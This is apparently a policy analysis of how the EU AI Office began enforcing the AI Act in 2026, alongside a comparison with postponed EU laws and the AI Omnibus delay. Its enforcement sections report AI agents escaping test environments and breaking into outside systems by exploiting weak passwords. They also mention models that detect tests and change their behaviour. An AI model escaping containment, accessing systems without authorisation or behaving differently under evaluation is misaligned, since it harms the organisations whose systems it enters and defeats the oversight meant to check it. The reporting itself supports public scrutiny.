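On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to investigate and punish providers of general-purpose AI models. It had 145 staff at the time. Two leading developers had just admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. By early December, the office had sent the developers several rounds of questions, but no fine or corrective order against any of them had become public.

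### The powers in order of severity

The Commission acts through the AI Office and has four powers over model providers:

1. It can request information (Article 91), such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
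2. It can evaluate a model (Article 92) if the answers are insufficient or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert about a systemic risk. The provider must then give the office or its appointed experts access to the model, if necessary including the source code.
3. It can require measures (Article 93). The office can tell a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the way the Commission settles competition cases.
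4. It can impose a fine (Article 101) of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company without going through the first three steps, because a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. Article 101, as enacted in 2024, sets the same maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, for ignoring a request or refusing access as for breaching the main duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Under that lower maximum, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could risk €200 million by staying silent instead of €600 million by handing over proof of a breach.

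The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges with a provider about how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Engineers and officials can probably clear up many questions faster this way than through lawyers. But outsiders cannot see what the provider promised, and the provider risks no fine under Article 91 for ignoring an informal question.

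Until August 2027, the AI Office cannot enforce the rules against models released before 2 August 2025, according to dpa's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

### The first formal requests

When its powers took effect, the AI Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the vacant post of lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

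Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

One set of requests, about safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name the recipients in August, but said the office had left out some providers because it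 was already in close dialogue with them.

The other set was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had either not published a summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had found that many developers' summaries were missing or lacked detail. This set received less attention than the safety questions, but it is a good example of routine supervision, because anyone can check whether a company has published its summary.

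The Commission titled the requests "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading given what it asked for. The law requires companies to answer, but according to Euractiv, a company that stays silent risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request.

### The summer incidents and the questions that followed

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing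 partner had misconfigured the environment, so the models had real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. They got in by fairly simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google and Meta also confirmed containment failures in September. Australia's prime minister revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal without authorisation.

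On 9 October, dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

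It is unclear whether the office sent new requests in October. Bloomberg reports that it did, but KultureGeek counts only two requests to each company. Virkkunen also described two steps to journalists in Lisbon in November: a request to all the main AI companies in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The October reports may therefore have revealed only that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the August request.

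The Commission's questions in November were more specific. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk says it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

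On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Both accounts can be true, since officials can plan a case before the Commission decides to open it. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

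### Does the Act cover internal testing?

Any case about the summer incidents would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks the law's drafters did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

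A Commission official, also speaking to Euronews, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why people outside the company need protection, but it does not address Scannell's point about the wording, because a laboratory that loses a virus has not put a product on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion also fits poorly, because both companies meant to test their models in isolation.

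The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing a model, as well as those of selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the company's failure to foresee and prevent the escape, so the Commission would not have to show that the escaped agent was a product. Virkkunen also reads the Act broadly, telling Reuters that it covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

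Scannell's side can reply that Article 55 sets out what a provider must do once the Act applies to it, while Article 2(8) determines whether the Act applies. This argument is strongest for a model the company never releases, and weaker if the company was already selling the model it tested, because the exemption covers only work done before release. The November question about which models caused the incidents could therefore matter a great deal in court.

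The dates could cause another dispute. Both companies disclosed the incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, although their duties already applied. They could argue that the Commission cannot punish them for conduct before that date. The Commission could reply that it is looking at how they assess risks now, which may be why it asked what they had changed since.

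A practical argument for exempting research is that a company that fears a fine for whatever a dangerous test reveals may run fewer such tests. But if the exemption covers escapes, it leaves a gap in public oversight, because a company may test its most capable models for months before release. During that time, the people whose systems an agent might attack would depend on the company's own precautions and on laws against hacking, which usually apply only after the damage has occurred.

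Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case would probably take years. Both companies have answered the Commission's questions, so the dispute has not stopped the AI Office from collecting information. But the dispute could become a serious obstacle if the office orders a company to change how it tests its models.

### Incidents the Commission learned of from the press

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, but she did not accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of hiding them. She said both companies had filed reports, and Reuters had reported as early as 31 July that both had briefed the Commission, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. She complained that these reports did not give a complete picture, and added that these and other companies sometimes seem not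 to know what their own agents are doing.

Her remark points to a weakness in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. A report reaches the AI Office only if the company notices an incident, considers it serious and believes the duty applies. A company that shares Scannell's view could decide in good faith that it need not report an escape during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Scientific Panel's experts have also raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

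Stricter reporting would be of limited help. Fladgate cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. The office's safety unit of 38 people could not read that many reports carefully, but if the companies report only the serious cases, the office has to trust their judgement about which those are. The office could check that judgement by asking for a sample of the unreported cases, which Article 91 would probably allow if the office accepts that the Act covers them.

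Information from outside the companies is useful for the same reason. An employee can use the whistleblower channel to report an escape that managers considered trivial, and a company that suffers an attack can disclose it publicly, but neither can report an attack that nobody has noticed.

### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent, because the Commission itself also enforces it against the largest companies. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, then others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

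The AI Office sent its first formal requests 22 days after its powers began. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the timing, formal proceedings would follow four to six months after that date, which is broadly similar to the pace of enforcement under the DSA. By that precedent, the lack of a fine after four months is normal.

The Commission compares less favourably if one counts from the start of the duties. Model providers have had to comply since August 2025, so proceedings in December 2026 would come 16 months later. The Commission had no formal powers over them for the first 12 months, but it had a year of dialogues to learn where the problems were. It still had to ask basic questions about security in August 2026.

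AI developers are also harder to investigate than online platforms. Anyone can open X and see whether it removes illegal posts, but a failed test inside a laboratory may never become public. This justifies some extra time for gathering facts. Early proceedings can be useful even without a fine. Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has published no findings against a model developer, so other developers cannot yet learn from its cases what it considers inadequate.

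### Pressure from Washington and from campaigners

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Soares reports that the Trump administration had already stepped up its criticism after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act.

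But American authorities are asking about the same incidents. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies. Virkkunen also pointed out that several US states are investigating. This makes it harder to portray the EU's questions as an attack on American business.

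There is no evidence that US pressure has slowed the AI Office. If the Commission waits until January to open proceedings, the reason could be politics or the need to read answers that arrived only on 24 November. The political situation is also changing. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier.

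Researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, are pushing the Commission to enforce the rules firmly. Before its enforcement powers took effect, they asked it to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares. The November open letter that asked the EU to verify developers' claims also called for the full range of enforcement measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

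Their call is most convincing on evaluations. A fine over the summer incidents could fail in court if judges accept Scannell's reading, and the other companies might then feel safer. The AI Office could, however, evaluate a model already on sale without first settling whether the Act covers testing, and it would no longer have to rely only on the developer's answers. It could learn whether the model tries to break out of a closed environment, but it would learn much less about how well the company guards its unreleased models.

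## What happened to other EU laws that were postponed

The high-risk duties are now due to start in December 2027 and August 2028, but legislators could move those dates again or cut the duties before they start. They have postponed other laws, with mixed results. MiFID II, a law on financial markets, started a year late and largely as written. The Medical Device Regulation also started a year late, and makers of older devices then got several more years to comply. Legislators delayed the Deforestation Regulation twice and cut some of its duties, and they cut far more from the rules on corporate sustainability.

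### Two laws that started a year late

MiFID II regulates trading venues and investment firms. Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2014, to apply from January 2017. In June 2016, they moved the date to 3 January 2018 through Directive (EU) 2016/1034, because the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, had to collect data on about 15 million financial instruments from about 300 trading venues and its computer systems would not be ready in time. A parallel regulation adjusted some technical points but did not change the main duties, and the law applied from the new date. From 2021, legislators relaxed parts of it, including the rules on how investors pay for research.

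The Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from May 2020. When the pandemic began, Regulation (EU) 2020/561 postponed it by a year to give manufacturers and hospitals more time, and it took effect in May 2021. Certifying devices already on sale was harder. Their makers had until May 2024 to get new certificates from notified bodies, the outside assessors that the AI Act also relies on, but there were too few assessors for the work, and hospitals risked losing devices they needed. In 2023, Regulation (EU) 2023/607 therefore extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

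This extension resembles the AI Act's legacy exemption in that a device loses its extra time if its design changes significantly. But device makers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 to qualify, and their extra time has an end date. The firm that launches hiring software in June 2027 doesn't have to apply for its exemption, which has no end date.

The content of the device law is now open to change as well. The Commission proposed revisions on 16 December 2025, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. They would relax the classification of some devices and end the requirement to renew certificates every five years. In July 2026, Parliament's rapporteur, the MEP in charge of the file, proposed more than 130 amendments. According to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*, some would simplify the rules further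 and others would restore duties that the Commission wanted to drop.

### The Deforestation Regulation

The Deforestation Regulation, adopted in May 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood. A company that imports cocoa, for example, must show that nobody cleared forest to grow it and that the farmer obeyed local law. It must also file a due diligence statement in an EU database. These duties were supposed to start on 30 December 2024.

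The first delay to the EU's deforestation law changed almost nothing except the dates. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) added 12 months so that companies, member states and exporting countries could be "fully prepared". Parliament had also wanted to change the law's content by creating a category of countries posing "no risk". According to *Deforestation law agreement with council gives companies extra year to comply*, a summary by the trade body PITA, Parliament gave this up, and the Commission promised to assess simpler requirements for countries that manage their forests well.

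In a statement attached to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation* (2024), the Commission said it would "explore additional simplifications" and keep reporting to a minimum. It also committed to having the database ready at least six months before the duties began.

The database for the EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) opened in December 2024, but by autumn 2025 the Commission expected much more traffic than it had planned for. It proposed simpler duties and a grace period for large and medium-sized companies. Parliament and the Council dropped the grace period and instead postponed the start to 30 December 2026, with six more months for most small firms, according to PITA's *EU Council and Parliament reach a deal on EUDR* (2025).

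This time the law's content changed too. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), a chocolate maker that buys cocoa from an importer no longer has to file its own statement or routinely check that the importer investigated the source. Large companies must still check when someone raises a well-founded concern. Small growers in low-risk countries file one simplified declaration and may give a postal address instead of map coordinates. The law no longer covers books, newspapers and other printed products. Legislators also dropped the separate impact assessments on extending the law and moved its general review from 2028 to 2030.

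Legislators could reduce the load on the database by cutting duties as well as by improving the software, because fewer duties meant fewer statements to process. But they also cited Draghi's competitiveness report, which the Commission used to justify the AI Omnibus. The competitiveness argument for cuts would have applied even if the database had worked perfectly.

Within months, another review followed, the Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026). The Commission estimated that all the simplifications together would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 percent. It declined to propose further changes to the basic text, partly because companies needed a stable law.

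The Commission can, however, change the list of products without a new law, and it did so over the summer. The European Commission's *EUDR*, a notice on the change, lists cattle hides, leather and retreaded tyres among the products removed. The Commission argued that EU leather companies have little chance of getting the necessary information from suppliers. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar i EUDR*, it also conceded that the removal could leave gaps and shift the risk of deforestation to other products. But the same measure also widens the law by adding coffee extracts and many palm oil products from December 2027.

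In early December 2026, the EU Deforestation Regulation was still due to start on the 30th, and the law firm Matheson advised companies to act now in its note *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Some governments were still not ready after two extra years. Ireland's bill on enforcement and penalties was still a draft, and the Commission had opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name or notify their authorities, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*. Extra time evidently helps only if governments use it, which matters for the AI Act because several member states still had no permanent regulator for it at the same point.

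### The companies that had prepared

Some of the strongest objections to the second delay to the EU's deforestation law came from companies that had to obey the law. In October 2025, 26 companies and other organisations, including Ferrero, Mars and Nestlé, wrote to the EU's environment commissioner. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé & other companies* (2025), the companies had invested "in good faith" that the timetable was reliable, and they expected a delay to raise their compliance costs, although its supporters presented it as simplification. They asked the Commission not to use an IT problem as grounds for reopening the law.

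In another statement, companies including Olam Agri, Barry Callebaut and Danone argued that reopening the anti-deforestation law would "penalize those who have invested in doing the right thing". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced the statement in *Companies and national alliances urge EU policymakers to uphold Anti-deforestation law's ambition*.

These companies had a commercial interest of their own, because a chocolate maker that has paid to trace its cocoa to the farm loses an advantage when its competitors no longer have to. But their complaint also points to a harm beyond the lost months. A company that prepared for 2024 and then watched two deadlines pass has learned that it would have done better to wait, and may prepare later for the next law.

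The preparation still had some public benefit. According to the Commission's review, at least 25 producer countries were running more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law by February 2026, and Ghana had mapped thousands of cocoa farms. The Commission had an interest in showing that its law was working, but these examples are specific enough to suggest that a law can change behaviour before it applies, as long as people expect it to apply eventually.

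According to the same review, the Commission expects the law to prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year. If the law had worked fully from its first day, two years of delay would have allowed another 416,000 hectares of deforestation, an area larger than Luxembourg. The real loss is probably smaller, because new laws take time to work and some countries had already begun to adapt.

### Corporate sustainability

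On the same day in February 2025, the Commission proposed delaying two corporate sustainability directives and cutting their requirements. One directive required companies to report on their environmental and social effects, and the other required the largest companies to look for abuses in their supply chains and act on them. The Commission argued that the rules burdened European companies and made them less competitive. Passing the delay first would spare companies the cost of preparing for duties that legislators might soon remove.

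Parliament and the Council passed the delay in April 2025 as Directive (EU) 2025/794, often called "stop the clock". It gave companies two more years to start reporting if they had not yet begun, and postponed the first supply chain duties by one year, to July 2028. The later directive restricted reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. It also raised the threshold for the supply chain duties from 1,000 employees to 5,000, dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan, and postponed the start again, to July 2029.

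A company with 2,000 employees that had been preparing to start examining its suppliers in 2029 no longer has to do so under EU law. The postponement was the first step towards removing this duty, which was meant to protect people working in the suppliers' factories.

The table compares the four laws.

| Law | Delay | Main stated reason | Changes to content | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
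| MiFID II | One year, to January 2018 | ESMA's data systems not ready | Technical changes with the delay; some rules relaxed from 2021 | In force since January 2018 |
| Medical Device Regulation | One year, to May 2021; older devices then got until the end of 2027 or 2028 | Pandemic; later, too few assessors and a risk of shortages | Main duties kept so far | In force; legislators negotiating a simpler version |
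| Deforestation Regulation | Two years in two steps, to December 2026 | Companies and states unprepared; later, an overloaded database and regulatory burden | Fewer statements, simpler rules for small growers, some products removed and others added | Due to start on 30 December |
| Corporate sustainability | Two years for reporting; two years in two steps for supply chain duties | Burden on companies and competitiveness | Far fewer companies covered; climate plans dropped | Narrower rules adopted; supply chain duties due in July 2029 |

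### What distinguishes the laws that lost content

The postponed laws differ most clearly in whether legislators changed the substance along with the date. They barely changed the substance of MiFID II, and it started on the new date. For the corporate sustainability rules, cuts were part of the plan from the start. The first delay to the deforestation law left the duties alone but the second changed them, so a delay limited to dates does not guarantee that the duties will stay the same. However, the Commission had promised to look for simplifications when it got the first delay, so changes to the duties had remained possible.

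The reason for a delay also affects how easily it can be extended. A missing database no longer justifies more time once it works, but regulatory burden can always be cited, because any law that requires something of companies can be made less burdensome. The long extensions for medical devices had a third reason, a shortage of goods. Companies know that legislators can hardly refuse more time when a missed deadline would take heart valves off the market.

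The effect of political majorities is harder to assess. Parliament approved the Deforestation Regulation, the sustainability rules and the AI Act before the June 2024 election, and a new Parliament further to the right amended all of them. In November 2025, the centre-right European People's Party relied on votes from groups to its right to pass Parliament's position on cutting the sustainability rules. But an election also took place between the adoption of MiFID II and its delay. An intervening election is not enough to predict cuts, because the new majority must also want a different law.

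### Where the AI Act fits

By these measures, the AI Act looks more like the Deforestation Regulation in 2025 than like MiFID II. The Omnibus changed both the Act's dates and its content. Its supporters cited late standards, a reason that expires once the standards are finished, but they also cited the burden on business, which can always be given as a reason for further cuts. Most of the MEPs who abstained in June 2026 came from groups that wanted more simplification, so there are votes available for another round.

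The chocolate makers asked the Commission to keep the deforestation deadline, whereas the companies that wrote about the AI Act asked for a delay. If most firms that sell high-risk systems have not yet spent much on compliance, few of them will have a commercial reason to defend the December 2027 date. That could change as the date approaches and some of them invest.

Legislators are already reconsidering the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices. Oliver Várhelyi, the health commissioner, said the medical device reform would move all the rules on AI into device law, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants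 the Commission to write rules for AI-based devices through delegated acts.

If this becomes law before August 2028, makers of AI scanners may never have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Patients could still get equivalent protection, and the committee also asked for rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in hospitals. But the plan goes further than the Omnibus, which kept medical devices under the AI Act. MEPs proposed changing that compromise less than five months after legislators published it in July.

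There are also reasons to expect the AI Act to fare better than the sustainability rules did. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 and kept most types of system in the high-risk category, while the sustainability cuts exempted most of the companies those rules had covered. The threat of shortages is also weaker than for medical devices, because most Annex III systems need no outside assessor. In May 2026 the Commission refused to reopen the deforestation law again, which shows that simplification sometimes stops.

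A late standard is the most likely excuse for a second delay. If the human oversight standard failed its vote and were still unfinished in autumn 2027, legislators would face the same choice they faced with the deforestation database. They could wait for the standard, apply the oversight duty without it, or weaken the duty.

### What four cases can support

These four laws cannot show how often a postponed EU law loses content. They are well known because people fought over them, and contested laws are more likely to be both delayed and cut. Legislators may also have postponed many technical rules that later applied without anyone noticing. Measuring the rate would require listing every EU law whose start date legislators changed and comparing each text before and after the change.

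The recent cases are also not independent of each other. The same Parliament and Commission handled the deforestation, sustainability and AI laws, as well as the rules on methane from imported oil, gas and coal, during the same campaign for simplification. Importers warned that they might not find enough fuel that complied with the methane rules while conflict in the Middle East strained energy markets. In November 2026 MEPs approved a two-year delay to those rules by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*. The Council had proposed one year. Four such laws in two years are good evidence about the current political climate, but weaker evidence about how postponement affects laws in general.

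Earlier experience was different. The environmental laws that Gravey and Jordan studied survived demands for cuts up to 2016, the year MiFID II was delayed. If the political climate changes again before December 2027, these older cases could be the better guide to what happens to the AI Act.

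## The case for and against calling the delay erosion

The European Commission and most national governments present the delay to the high-risk duties as a repair to a law that was not ready. Digital rights and consumer groups call it a rollback. A less common view is that oversight of the most capable AI models stayed intact, while oversight of hiring software and other everyday systems weakened. Legislators could still cut or postpone the high-risk duties again.

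### Repair

The legislators gave their reasons for the delay in recital 40 of the Omnibus, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces. They wrote that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, so keeping the August 2026 date would have made the duties less effective and more expensive to follow. They also wrote that having support ready on time reduces the risk of "uneven application of the rules across Member States".

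Officials made the same case in public. The European Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new dates would help ensure that standards and other tools are ready before the rules apply. In the Council's press release on the EEAS website, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, spoke of "greater legal certainty" and more harmonised implementation. Virkkunen said the deal made it easier to innovate "without lowering the bar on safety", according to Finance Connect.

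The best argument that the delay protects oversight is that a duty protects nobody if no authority can enforce it. Rost notes that 14 of the 27 member states had not named a single authority by the legal deadline, a year before the high-risk duties were due to start. Starting on time without enforcement could also have done lasting damage, because companies that learned in the first year that nobody was checking might have kept ignoring the law after checks began.

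Some supporters of the delay were keener on it than others. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* describes "general unease" among national governments about the omnibus approach, although they later adopted the law. The companies that called for a pause in July 2025 wanted it to last two years and to include relief for model developers.

### Erosion

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and five other groups, makes the fullest case against the delay. The groups urged MEPs to reject what they called "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

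They worry first about people who go without protection during the delay. Employers, lenders and police forces can use high-risk systems for another 16 months without the Act's safeguards, and EDRi argues that this is "not a neutral administrative choice". *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the delay the most consequential change in the law. Kroet quotes Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch, who warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. He was talking about the Commission's wider digital package, which would also loosen data protection rules.

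These groups also object to the legacy exemption. EDRi says it encourages providers to launch systems before the duties start. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), which advised the negotiators, opposed both the longer exemption and the delay. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky also called the exemption a loophole.

EDRi's broadest argument is about precedent. It describes a pattern in which companies call a safeguard a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification and then press for delays and exceptions. If this works, EDRi argues, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena" where companies can reopen a law they failed to stop. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out that companies that prepared on time lose out. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* warns that the Commission's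 new power to limit some duties for products could lead to further deregulation.

Academic support for the charge is weaker. Rost, who wrote before Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus, rates the Act's accountability as "strained" but its capacity for correcting AI systems as "adequate". He says the deferral raises the question of whether the regime can correct itself, but he does not answer it. One could read the delay as self-correction, because legislators saw that their timetable had failed and changed it, or as a failure to self-correct, because they moved the date instead of fixing the preparations in time to meet it.

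The campaigners' alternative to a delay also has a timing problem. EDRi wanted better guidance, properly funded authorities and usable compliance tools, much of which the Commission and member states could have provided in 2025. But when Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the duties were due to apply in less than seven weeks, which was too little time to train inspectors in 14 countries. EDRi's argument is therefore more convincing as criticism of the earlier preparations than as advice on how to vote in June.

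### A different answer for each part of the Act

DLA Piper, a law firm, writes that the Omnibus is neither a suspension of the AI Act nor "a wholesale deregulation of AI in the EU". Legal 500 calls "postponement" an incomplete description because much of the Act already applies and the Omnibus adds prohibitions and enforcement powers.

The dates support the view that oversight of advanced AI held while oversight of everyday uses slipped, though neither firm says this. Model developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's powers over those developers began in August 2026, both as planned. Campaigners on advanced AI also treat these rules as useful. According to Uuk, the November open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls for full enforcement of these rules.

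This view matches what different people experience. A hospital worried about an AI agent breaking into its network has a regulator that can question the developer. A job applicant worried about how an AI system ranks them has to wait until December 2027 for most of the Act's protections. Success in one area does not make up for failure in the other, so an average of the two would not describe either situation.

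But oversight can erode even when rules start on time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months into enforcement, the AI Office had asked questions but published no findings against a developer. It also has too few staff, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal testing.

Disclosure can reveal how a simple scoring program works, but Rost notes that some advanced models detect when they are being tested, with up to 80 percent accuracy, and change their behaviour. A developer could then run every test the Act requires and honestly report misleading results. Oversight of advanced models has therefore held in the sense that the duties and powers are in place, but its effect on developers remains largely unproven.

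### Was the lateness a good enough reason?

Both sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. The European Parliament's research service confirms that member states were late in naming authorities and that standards and compliance tools were also late. EDRi does not deny these problems, but says the EU should have solved them without reopening the law.

Legislators postponed all the high-risk duties together because the standards were late. That reason is much better for requirements such as representative training data than for keeping logs or telling applicants about the software, which companies could have done without a standard.

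Supporters of the delay can reply that a partial start would also cause problems. A small firm would have to comply in two stages, perhaps paying for legal advice twice, and companies would argue about which duties needed a standard. These are fair objections to a complicated split, but weaker ones to keeping a few simple duties. The data protection authorities had suggested something similar in January 2026, early enough for legislators to work out a short list of duties.

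Recital 40 also gives higher implementation costs as a reason for not keeping the date. That argument is also weak for the duty to tell applicants about software, because telling them costs little. The lateness therefore justified a narrower delay than the one the legislators adopted.

### Is a delay with a fixed end a loss?

Supporters of the delay can point out that the law already sets a date for the duties in Articles 14 and 26 to start. The 16-month delay is also short compared with the decades that the AI Act may last. If erosion means a lasting loss of oversight, a temporary gap is not erosion.

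But the harm done during the gap may last after the law takes effect. If hiring software wrongly rejects a nurse in March 2027, the duties that begin nine months later will not get her the job or recreate logs that nobody kept. That harm is a good reason to object to the delay, but it does not by itself show that oversight is eroding. If it did, even a two-week delay that harmed one person would count as erosion.

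Unlike the delay itself, the legacy exemption has no fixed end for most private users, so part of a temporary delay could become a lasting loss. In recital 39, the legislators call the exemption a "grace period", though grace periods normally expire. Nobody knows yet how large the loss will be, because it depends on how many systems companies launch before the cut-off and how soon they redesign them.

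### Can new bans and powers make up for postponed duties?

Raouna presented the simpler rules and the ban on sexual deepfakes as parts of the same achievement. BEUC also welcomed the ban as "long overdue" and noted that the Act keeps its stricter rules for credit scoring and insurance, but it considered the delay a serious setback. EDRi went further and warned against using "a headline ban" to make a deregulatory package look good for people's rights.

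EDRi has the better argument about the exchange. Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year and can propose additions, so legislators did not need to delay anything to ban undressing apps. The Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to law, which may have been quicker and therefore better for victims, but the delay did not help the ban pass sooner.

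The ban also protects different people from a different harm. It helps a woman whose colleague wants to make a fake nude image of her, but not a job applicant whom software underrates. EDRi agrees that the abuse is serious, but fears that vague definitions in the ban could lead companies to block lawful sexual content and health information.

The AI Office's new powers come closer to compensating for the delay, because the office now supervises some high-risk systems. If a model developer sells its own hiring software in 2027, the office can demand access to the software and inspect the company's premises. But it cannot penalise the company for leaving out an override function until December, when the duty to provide one starts. The powers will be valuable once such duties apply, but until then they mainly help to enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules.

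### What the votes can and cannot answer

The delay has a solid democratic basis. MEPs from the centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups cast 338 of the 423 votes for the Omnibus in June, according to HowTheyVote.eu. All but one of the 168 centre-right MEPs who took part voted for it. The liberals wanted it to simplify the rules further, according to Szczepanski.

This shows that the Commission did not take the duties away on its own. The legislators who set the 2026 date had the right to change it, and a later majority can change it back. The delay could still be erosion, because a parliament can lawfully reduce protection, and an applicant would still not get her logs even if the vote were unanimous.

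Some critics see the use of a lawful process as part of the danger. Liberties complains of an "accelerated, unprecedented legislative process". EDRi warns that any political majority could use the same shortcut to weaken other rights. Bermeo's work on democratic backsliding lends some support to this concern, because lawful changes that look technical are hard to recognise and resist. But Bermeo studied leaders who weakened the checks on their own power, whereas the EU's legislators mainly gave companies more time and did not weaken elections, courts or the press.

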